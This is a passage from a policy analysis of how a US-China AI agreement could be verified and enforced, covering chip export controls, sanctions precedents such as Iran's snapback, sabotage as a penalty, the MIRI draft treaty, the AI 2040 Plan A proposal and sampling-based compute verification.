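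A rough calculation suggests why a larger compute advantage adds so little lead time. IFP says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold each year. If Chinese developers learned of every improvement immediately, having a tenth of the compute would put them about a year behind, and having a hundredth would put them about two years behind. The actual lag is shorter than this, possibly because distillation helps them or because they concentrate their chips on a few models.

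It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused, because IFP's figures do not show how far behind China would have been without them. IFP also supports tighter controls. The estimate of China's compute is uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because little is known about renting and smuggling. If China had twice as much compute as IFP assumes, the tenfold advantage would be fivefold.

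Beijing's own decisions account for part of the shortage in 2026. Letting in the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong would have increased China's compute at the end of 2025 by almost a third. Some leading Chinese models also probably depended on chips that the controls were meant to withhold. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese models suggesting they were trained on banned Blackwell chips. The eight-month lag therefore reflects controls with large gaps and is weak evidence of what strict controls would achieve.

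Chinese companies expect the new rule to hurt. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China". Shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 per cent at one point on the day after BIS released the rule, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Investors apparently thought the rule would slow Chinese AI and speed up Chinese chipmaking.

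### Standing and conditional denial

The United States could use its chip controls to support an AI agreement in two ways. It could keep withholding chips whatever China did (standing denial), or it could supply chips while China complied and stop if China cheated (conditional denial).

Standing denial is simpler. It works even if monitors never find the covert project, and no government has to decide to punish anyone. But it also gives up the threat of a cut-off. Suppose that in the earlier starting case, where the penalty for cheating was 100, the loss of foreign chips accounts for 60 of it and trade sanctions for the other 40. Standing denial leaves only the 40. If it also cuts the gain from cheating from 100 to 40, the break-even detection probability is

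p* = (40 − 5) / (40 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 40) = 67%

This is only slightly better than the 73 per cent in the starting case. The earlier table gave 43 per cent for the same cut in the gain, but it assumed the penalty stayed at 100. If denial cut the gain only to 60, the break-even level would rise to 81 per cent, and monitors would need to catch more projects than before. On these numbers, standing denial makes deterrence easier only if it more than halves the gain.

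Withholding chips whether or not China joins an agreement also gives it less reason to join. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state complies partly because it receives a reward that the other side can withdraw. Access to American chips could be that reward, but only if the United States were willing to grant it.

IFP argues that a longer American lead would increase US leverage in negotiations and give American companies time to manage risks. Both could be true. The leverage would depend on conditional denial, in which the United States withholds chips but is willing to sell them in return for concessions. The fewer chips China has, the more it might concede to get them, provided it believes the offer.

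### How a stockpile weakens the threat

A state can weaken conditional denial by stockpiling chips before it cheats, though the stock loses value as chips break down and newer ones overtake them. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips when Trump approved its sale in December 2025, and two generations behind by November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

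Suppose a chip loses 30 per cent of its value each year, and a state makes 300,000 H100-equivalents a year and imports another million. After three years of imports, the supplier discovers a violation and stops exports to the state. The table compares the state's stock with what it would have had if imports had continued, and with the stock of a state that never imported chips. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents, adjusted for the loss of value.

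| Years after the cut-off | Supply continues | Supply stops | No imports at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 3.29 | 2.29 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 1.91 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 3.82 | 1.63 | 0.88 |

A year after the cut-off, the state has 30 per cent less compute than it would have had, and after three years it has 57 per cent less. Even then, it has almost twice as much as the state that never had imports. A covert project that needed only a year could finish before the cut-off did it much harm.

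A stockpile's loss of value matters less if the state only wants to reach a fixed level of AI capability. Its old chips still run at the same speed when newer ones appear elsewhere, and better training methods let it do more with them each year, so the stockpile could become more useful over time.

A supplier could keep a buyer's stock of chips small by delivering them in small batches or by selling only as many as the buyer needed for declared work. It could also rent out computing power in data centres abroad. Rented chips stay in the owner's building, so the owner can cut off access the day someone discovers a violation, leaving the customer with no stock.

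Renting chips might also help a covert project less than buying them, because someone else runs the building that houses them. The next table applies the earlier model to four policies. In the second row, the cut-off removes 30 per cent of the state's compute in the first year, so the penalty for losing chips falls from 60 to 18.

| Policy | Gain | Penalty | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold, cut-off takes full effect at once | 100 | 100 | 73% |
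| Chips sold, stockpile softens the cut-off | 100 | 58 | 87% |
| Standing denial | 40 | 40 | 67% |
| Chips withheld, computing power rented | 40 | 100 | 43% |

Renting does best here because it keeps the threat of cutting off access without adding to the hidden stock. This assumes that rented computing does not help the covert project. But a customer can download a model it trained abroad and keep using it after losing access, and the data centre's owner may not know what the customer is training. If renting raised the gain from 40 to 60, the break-even level would be 56 per cent, still lower than for the other three policies.

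This makes the November rule hard to judge as a tool against cheating. Before the rule, IFP forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027. If BIS refuses most licences, the United States will lose the supply it could most easily cut off. If BIS grants licences that it can withdraw, it will have a basic form of conditional denial, although nobody designed the rule for that purpose.

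### Whether China would stay dependent

In making the case for selling to China, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that Chinese AI companies should build on American technology, and that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Some US officials came to a similar view in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. They concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer models could slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

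Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, since Huang has called China a $50 billion opportunity. But it also applies to an AI agreement. A state that runs its AI industry on American chips and the software written for them would lose more from a cut-off than one with a domestic alternative. Supporters of tighter controls reply that supplies are limited, so every chip sold to China is one that an American developer can't use.

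The H200 episode suggests that the United States cannot make China dependent on American chips without Beijing's cooperation. Beijing required companies to explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs, then held back most of the chips they had ordered. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 90 per cent of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, and argues that American restrictions have sped up this shift. The share is high partly because few foreign chips are entering China, so it does not mean that the country has enough chips.

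China also objects to the controls themselves. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security. China also complains that the rule broke an understanding between the two leaders. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. US officials had complained that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

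That bargain was a form of conditional denial, and its troubles show how hard it is to keep the conditions clear. BIS issued the rule three days before Trump met Xi. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic quoted by Global Times, attributed it to domestic politics and rivalry between US departments. If Beijing believes it may lose chips whatever it does, the threat of a cut-off gives it no reason to comply. An AI agreement would need to specify which violations would stop chip supplies and who would decide whether one had occurred.

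China can threaten to withhold supplies too. It has suspended until November 2027 its restrictions on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A separate truce on rare earths expires on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. A US president might hesitate to cut off China's chips if American factories would lose their rare-earth magnets as a result, which lowers q, the chance that the penalty is imposed.

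### Chips that are harder to count

Denial can also weaken verification by moving demand to chips that monitors cannot see. IFP forecast that smuggled chips would provide 7 per cent of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, compared with about 33 per cent from renting. If the new rule ended all the renting and smugglers replaced a quarter of what China lost, China would have about 75 units of compute for every 100 it would otherwise have had. The smuggled part would rise from 7 units to about 15, or a fifth of the new total.

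Chinese-made chips pose the same problem, because only China has full records of them. Controls on chipmaking machines reduce this problem. If China could make very few chips, nearly all of its supply would come from American designers, whose sales records BIS could collect in the registry that IFP proposes. A government that cared most about catching a covert project might therefore restrict the machines tightly while renting China computing power or selling it chips that report their location. In 2025 and 2026 Washington did roughly the opposite, letting some of the machines through and then blocking the rentals.

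Such a policy would work only while China could not supply itself. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent. Those figures suggest the United States will have chips worth offering, or threatening to withhold, for at least two more years.

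## What sanctions have done to nuclear programmes and trade rivals

Besides denying chips to a state that breaks an AI agreement, other states could impose tariffs, freeze its assets or stop selling it other goods. Nobody has used sanctions to enforce an AI agreement, but the United States has used them against nuclear programmes for about 50 years, and the United States and China have used trade restrictions against each other. These cases give evidence about two terms in the earlier model, the size of the penalty (S) and the chance that other states impose it (q).

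### Why successful threats are hard to see

*ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) argues that the threat of sanctions works mainly by deterring leaders from starting a nuclear weapons programme. Leaders who start anyway have usually decided that the bomb is worth being sanctioned for, so imposing the sanctions rarely changes their minds. Counting the programmes that sanctions stopped therefore misses most of the sanctions' effect, just as counting speeding tickets misses the drivers who slowed down to avoid one.

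Suppose 20 states would start nuclear programmes if nobody threatened them. The threat of sanctions deters 15. The other five start programmes and face sanctions, and one gives up. A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would find one success in five, although sanctions, threatened or imposed, had prevented or ended 16 of the 20 programmes.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that the threat of American sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law. Sanctions have failed over the same period to stop programmes already under way. The deterrent effect was strongest in states that depended on the United States for trade and security. The states that still pursued a bomb were insulated, inward-looking regimes with less to lose. Miller analysed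 a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail.

Nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's Nicholas Miller. Sanctions against existing programmes have a much poorer record. Saunders and colleagues report that Miller's 2018 book found three successes in 22 cases. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

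Sanctions can still work once imposed if the target didn't expect them. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before Congress passed the new laws, so they didn't expect the penalty. Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down after facing broader sanctions than they had expected. An AI agreement that listed its penalties in advance would have to rely on the threat of them, because a state that cheated anyway would already have taken them into account.

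The decline in new programmes has other possible causes. Two of the reviewers note that supplier states also began restricting nuclear exports in the mid-1970s. Most countries had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by the end of the period, although Miller found a similar pattern whether or not he accounted for membership. The evidence that the threat deterred some states is good, but the exact number is unknown.

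Even a penalty written into law can lapse, as US sanctions on Pakistan did. The United States cut off aid over Pakistan's nuclear programme in 1979, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet forces. In 1981 Congress let the president waive the sanctions, and aid resumed while the nuclear programme continued.

China fits Miller's pattern poorly. It trades heavily with the United States and its allies, so it is far from insulated. But it does not rely on American troops or military aid, and it can hurt the American economy in return.

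### How often imposed sanctions succeed

The best-known general record of economic sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. The 1990 edition counted 40 successes in 115 cases since the First World War, or about a third. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on two measures: how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted, and how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a partial victory could qualify.

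In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes to check whether each involved a real concession that force or some other cause could not explain better.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct or indirect use of force settled the matter | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
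| Not economic sanctions by his definition, mostly trade disputes | 6 |
| Evidence too unclear to decide | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Five successes in 115 cases is about 4 per cent. Much of the difference between the two counts comes from definitions. If sanctions weaken a state and an invasion then defeats it, Hufbauer and his co-authors may give the sanctions some credit, but Pape gives them none. His standard fits an AI agreement better, since sanctions there would be meant to avoid a war. Both counts are weak evidence about deterrence, because they leave out states that quietly complied.

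Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) explains why sanctions are especially unlikely to make a rival concede. A state that gives way to a rival loses something it may need in their next dispute, and it may also invite further demands. If it expects many such disputes, it will endure serious harm before it concedes. The same expectation makes the other side keener to impose sanctions, so governments use them most readily against the states least likely to give in. An ally that expects little future conflict has less to lose by conceding.

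The nuclear record is broadly consistent with Drezner's argument. Bell et al. (2023) list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the friendly states that the United States coerced or persuaded to end nuclear programmes. North Korea, by contrast, built its bomb under sanctions. The United States and China expect to remain rivals, so Drezner's argument suggests that sanctions would probably not make either abandon a covert AI project it had already begun.

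### Sanctions on Iran up to 2018

Iran is the closest precedent for a penalty tied to a monitored agreement. The UN Security Council first sanctioned it in December 2006 for refusing to stop enriching uranium. Iran kept building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and had about 19,000 by 2013.

In 2012 the United States and the European Union went much further, restricting Iran's banks and oil sales, and its oil exports roughly halved. Under a 2015 agreement with six major powers and the EU, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Sanctions probably contributed a good deal to this result, but Iran had also elected a more conciliatory president, and the United States had stopped insisting that Iran end all enrichment.

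In 2018 Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement and reimposed American sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was complying. Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that such decisions weaken later threats. A state that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to comply. Iraq remained under sanctions after dismantling its weapons programmes. Libya gave up its own programmes in 2003, and in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow Libya's leader.

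The earlier model can include this problem. Let a be the chance that a state suffers the penalty even though nobody has caught it cheating, whether or not it is in fact complying. The break-even detection probability becomes

p* = (G − c) / (G(1 − r) + (q − a)S)

The penalty deters cheating only to the extent that q exceeds a. In the starting case, where q is 0.5, raising a from zero to 0.3 lifts the break-even detection rate from 73 to 95 per cent. If a reaches 0.5, the penalty deters nothing, so no detection rate would be high enough. Making and keeping a promise to lift sanctions therefore matters as much as threatening to impose them.

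### How snapback got around the veto

The 2015 negotiators had to plan for an Iranian violation. Normally the Security Council can impose sanctions only if none of its five permanent members vetoes them, and Iran could hope for protection from Russia or China. The solution, known as snapback, reversed the vote:

1. A participant in the agreement notifies the Council of "significant non-performance".
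2. A 30-day period begins.
3. The Council may vote to continue the relief from sanctions.
4. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return automatically.

A permanent member that wanted sanctions back could veto the resolution in step 3. The sanctions would then return without a new vote, so Iran's friends could not veto them.

The snapback procedure worked as written in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered it in August. The Council failed to continue sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. They include an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and an asset freeze.

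Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the Western powers had broken the agreement themselves and so had lost the right to trigger snapback, and they obstructed the committee that oversees the sanctions. By September 2026 Washington considered the committee operational, but Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, described it as paralysed. That month Russia and China also vetoed a proposal to keep the UN experts monitoring the sanctions for another year, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The sanctions remained in force, but the vote ended the UN's independent check on whether states applied them. Enikos' *ΟΗΑ* reports that France suggested willing states might set up their own monitoring group, as they had for North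 Korea.

Snapback has not brought Iran back into compliance. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran's violations to the Security Council. The sanctions' effect is hard to isolate because of a war that began with American and Israeli strikes in February. In June Iran and the United States agreed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive some sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The agreement soon collapsed over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and talks were still deadlocked on 1 December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

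### Whether an AI agreement could copy it

A US-China agreement would need something like snapback even more than the Iran agreement did, because both countries can veto Security Council sanctions. But snapback restores sanctions that the Council has already approved, and the Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. Each country would therefore have to vote in advance for sanctions against itself.

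They would also have to accept that a single accuser could trigger the penalty. This protects the accuser from the other side's allies, but it also makes it easier to punish an honest state. A panel of technical experts could review the evidence first, though it would need a deadline so that a cheat could not delay the review until the covert project had finished.

Automatic sanctions also depend on the states that have to apply them. Suppose snapback raises q from 0.5 to 0.9, but half of the target's trading partners ignore the sanctions, so the penalty falls from 100 to 50. The break-even level is then 95/125, or 76 per cent, slightly worse than the 73 per cent in the starting case.

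A simpler version would avoid the Council. Each side could grant the other benefits that expired every few months, such as chip licences or lower tariffs, and renew them only after satisfactory inspections. No third country would have to act, and the accused state could not block the penalty. Political leaders would still decide whether to renew the benefits, and recent trade policy shows how they may use that power.

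### The Affiliates Rule and rare earths

In September 2025 BIS tried to close a large gap in American export controls. Foreign companies on its Entity List need licences for American goods, but they could often buy through subsidiaries that weren't on the list. The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes are added together, so a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another would fall under the rule.

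BIS issued the rule on 29 September. Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, vehicles, weapons and advanced chips. China dominates the processing of heavy rare earths and had required export licences for seven of these metals since April. The new controls would have required foreign companies to get Beijing's permission to export products made in other countries if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of the products' value. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on selling China critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

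Trump and Xi settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its new rare-earth controls in exchange. The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks.

The Affiliates Rule was due to return in November 2026, but the two governments extended their truce to 10 January 2027, and BIS extended its suspension of the rule to the same date. BIS left the rule unchanged and gave no substantive reason for the extension, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). China extended its own suspension of new rare earth controls on 9 November, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

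Beijing also banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many observers saw as retaliation for American chip controls. It suspended the ban after the Busan meeting. On 24 November 2026, five days after the American limits on chip rentals took effect, it extended the suspension by two months, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

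| Measure | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

VOA notes that ordinary licensing and a separate ban on sales to American military users still apply to these minerals. The truce may not last, because Washington has announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity.

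### Whether a penalty on a large economy would last

From its issue to 10 January 2027, the Affiliates Rule will have been in force for 42 of 468 days, or 9 per cent of the time. Suppose states were certain to penalise a breach of an AI agreement but kept the penalty in place for only 9 per cent of its intended life. Then q, the share of the penalty that a cheat can expect to suffer, would be 0.09. The break-even level of detection in the starting case would be 95/89, or 107 per cent, so even certain detection would not deter cheating.

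One suspended rule isn't enough to estimate q in general. The Affiliates Rule was meant to stop evasion of export controls rather than to punish a broken agreement, and American leaders might take a covert AI project more seriously. Washington kept its main chip controls throughout the truce. It also kept high tariffs on Chinese goods, although the Busan deal cut the average from 57 to 47 per cent, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). Some penalties on a large economy can therefore last for years.

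Each government got the other to suspend a measure it disliked, which could count as a success for economic pressure, but a different kind of success from enforcing a rule. Under an AI agreement, a cheat could use the same method, threatening to withhold rare earths until the injured state dropped its sanctions. If the injured state gave in, the cheat would escape the penalty and its covert project might still be running.

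Making the penalty return automatically didn't change the outcome either. The Affiliates Rule was due to come back unless BIS acted, much like sanctions under a snapback, and BIS acted in time to prevent that. Automatic return constrains a government only if lifting the penalty is difficult. Congress could require its own approval for any suspension, though Pakistan's case shows that Congress may also put other interests first.

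The injured state can also make retaliation hurt less. If the United States had several years' supply of rare earths, or its allies could process enough of them, China's threat would lose much of its force. That would make the American penalty more believable without making it larger. Having more states impose the penalty could also help, as long as they stood to lose little by joining in.

### Sabotage as an alternative penalty

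Sanctions may be too slow or weak to deter a state that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts another penalty, in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others through AI. The paper, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls the resulting deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction". The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war it could not survive.

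The attacks they describe range from spying and covert tampering with a training run, through cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, to bombing the building. To limit the danger, they want states to say clearly which actions would lead to which responses, and to build data centres away from cities.

In the model, sabotage mainly lowers r, the share of the gain that a cheat keeps after discovery. If sabotage destroyed the whole gain and sanctions stayed the same, the break-even level in the starting case would fall from 73 to 63 per cent. If sabotage worked only half the time, the level would be 68 per cent. Without sanctions, even perfect sabotage would leave the level at 95 per cent, the same as for Iklé's restorative measures. Sabotage is therefore more useful alongside sanctions than in place of them, unless it also destroys something the state values for other reasons.

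Critics object mainly to the risk of escalation, which three RAND researchers raised in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A government that discovers tampering may not know whether its rival intends to stop one training run or to prepare for war. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state. Hendrycks and his co-authors place quieter methods first partly for this reason. But if a quiet attack fails, the attacker must accept the failure or do something more dangerous.

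Sabotage also depends on detection, because a state must know what its rival is doing before it can decide to attack. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has called this the strategy's observability problem. If a state attacked whenever its analysts were 69 per cent sure, as in the earlier example of combined clues, it would hit an innocent site almost a third of the time. A government can lift mistaken sanctions and pay compensation, but it can't undo an attack that killed people. An attack also leaves intact any copies of the model that the rival has stored elsewhere.

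Attacking a country's nuclear sites can make later monitoring harder, as happened in Iran. Israel and the United States struck Iran's sites in June 2025. Inspectors have since had no access to any nuclear site except the Bushehr power station, according to a British statement in Asharq Al-Awsat's *مجلس الأمن يقر بحث تنفيذ عقوبات إيران*. The IAEA had estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg, but can no longer confirm what has happened to it. France told the Security Council that this is more than ten times the amount at which inspectors can't rule out the making of a bomb. The American withdrawal and Iran's later cuts to inspectors' access had already weakened verification and contributed to this outcome. The strikes damaged the plants but also left the outside world knowing less about the uranium. A state that feared attacks on its data centres might likewise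 shut out inspectors.

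## Two draft AI agreements and the hidden project they must deter

Two groups of researchers have drafted agreements to limit AI development, though governments have not. In November 2025 the research institute MIRI released a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal to slow that progress instead. Both plans would put nearly all of the world's AI chips under inspection, so a cheating state would have to rely on chips the inspectors missed.

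### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit AI training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP):

- above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model;
- between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval and monitoring;
- below 10^22 FLOP, they need neither.

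Some existing models exceed the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The limit is low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. People could keep using today's models. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect.

The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and bring them into monitored sites. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside those sites. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper limit. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would pass the upper limit in 29 days, and cooling equipment like that on a hospital roof could be enough for it.

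A cheater would gain little by exceeding the limit once, since models of that size already exist. A training run a thousand times larger would take the same 1,000 chips about 80 years. The danger is that better methods would gradually let a small run produce a much more capable model.

States could investigate a suspected violation by combining intelligence, whistleblowers' reports and short-notice inspections. The coalition would first apply ordinary pressure, such as sanctions and visa bans, and if necessary would disrupt the project itself. This approach would punish the violator and try to take away its gain, but it also carries the risk of escalation that critics see in sabotage.

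The draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the treaty, and that inspectors might be exposed to sensitive information. It says the halt might have to last for decades, which is a long time for both governments to keep making those sacrifices.

### AI 2040: Plan A

Plan A is a year-by-year story in which the two governments reach a deal in 2029. Its six authors present it as a recommendation, not a prediction (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). The deal would ban an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves.

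During the first year nobody may train new models, though companies can still run existing ones. Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on AI capabilities. Both countries raise the ceiling together until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. The ceiling then stays at that level until 2040, when a careful move towards superintelligence begins.

Under Plan A, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are the first to declare their chips. Within a year, every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, does the same. The chips then move to licensed data centres that the other country can audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write the plan, calls these "whitesites".

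Developers would have to publish almost all their AI research, including how they train their models, though customers' use of AI would stay private. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post supporting the plan, describes this openness as the main way the countries would decide what to regulate. Rival companies and foreign governments could study the published records and warn about a dangerous experiment.

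The response to a violation would depend on how much it frightened other states. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's director, suggests diplomatic protests, tariffs or export controls for lesser disputes. The last resort is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's. The owner would then presumably destroy its chips to keep its rival from using them. The two countries could also design chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending a code.

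This penalty is much larger than most sanctions but less certain. If the United States destroyed China's new data centres, it would have to expect to lose its own. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, pointed out that China might bet that the United States would hold back. Kokotajlo agreed that the losses would be huge, and said this was intentional, so that states would use the threat only against something they feared even more.

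Suppose the penalty S in the earlier model rises from 100 to 1,000. If the chance q that anyone imposes it falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the break-even detection probability stays at 73 per cent. It drops to 53 per cent if q falls only to 0.1, and rises to 95 per cent if q falls to 0.02. The larger penalty therefore helps only if the threat to use it remains believable enough to keep q above 0.05.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
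|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Delay superintelligence until about 2040 |
| Limit on training | 10^24 FLOP | A rising ceiling on ability |
| AI research | Dangerous research banned | Almost all research published |
| World's stock of chips | Brought under monitoring | Monitored, and growing very quickly |
| Strongest response | Disrupt the forbidden project | Destroy data centres built after the deal |

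### Checking work at declared sites

Both plans depend on knowing what declared chips are doing. Monitors would need to check that an operator has described its work truthfully, that the work follows the rules, and that no chips at the site are doing anything else.

The most detailed scheme for the declared sites comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2025. It has two main parts. Data centres would install monitoring hardware built for that one purpose, which is easier for both sides to examine than a general computer. The two sides would also create a data centre that both trust, where they could test sensitive work without revealing it to each other. A check could work as follows:

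1. The monitoring hardware records a digital fingerprint of the data entering and leaving a group of chips. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The operator declares what the chips were doing and divides the work into short segments.
3. Monitors pick some segments at random.
4. The operator sends the programs and data for those segments to the trusted data centre, which runs them again.
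5. The trusted centre compares the results with the fingerprints and tests whether the work followed the rules. It reports only whether the segments passed.

Monitors don't have to repeat all the work. If a share f of the segments breaks the rules and monitors check n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of segments break the rules, 300 checks would catch a violation about 95 per cent of the time:

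1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

The number of checks needed depends on the share of forbidden work, and hardly at all on the total number of segments.

| Share of segments that break the rules | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A cheat therefore has reason to hide a small amount of forbidden work inside a very large data centre. In a centre with a million chips, 0.1 per cent of the work still amounts to 1,000 chips running full-time.

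The formula assumes that every check of a bad segment reveals the violation. If the trusted centre recognised only half of the bad segments it checked, 300 checks would catch the violation 78 per cent of the time instead of 95. Honest work could also fail a check, because chips can give slightly different answers when they add the same numbers in a different order. If this happened in one check in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks would be 26 per cent, so monitors would need to investigate a mismatch before accusing anyone.

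The timing of the checks matters too. Monitors who spread 300 checks evenly over a year would have only a 22 per cent chance of catching the same violation in its first month. Kokotajlo similarly worries that a company could break the rules as soon as its monthly auditors left, and he prefers public records that update continuously.

Sampling also cannot catch work that the operator never recorded. To find it, monitors could compare the declared work with the chips' total capacity. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its declared work accounts for only 6.8 million chip-hours, the missing time equals about 556 chips running all month. Those chips might have been idle or broken, so the monitors would need other evidence, such as power use, to tell whether they were running.

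Re-running a segment proves what the computer did, but experts must still decide whether that computation was allowed. Kokotajlo warns that a company could disguise forbidden training as harmless safety research, and that a small team of government auditors might not notice.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification so that no single device has to be perfect. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and the other three rely on people and include whistleblower programmes. A state that secretly altered its chips would still have to deceive the separate devices and keep its staff quiet.

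### How ready the technology is

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot currently verify rules on what data centres compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries will use AI for secret work and that treaties may need to cover that work. Even after five years, they expect only limited verification of rules on AI weapons.

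Alexander is more optimistic and thinks the technology could be ready in one or two years. He says he recently recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he may be unusually well informed or hopeful. Plan A allows for some delay by pausing all training in the first year, because it is easier for inspectors to confirm that nobody is training anything than to tell permitted training from forbidden training. The MIRI draft would similarly begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips.

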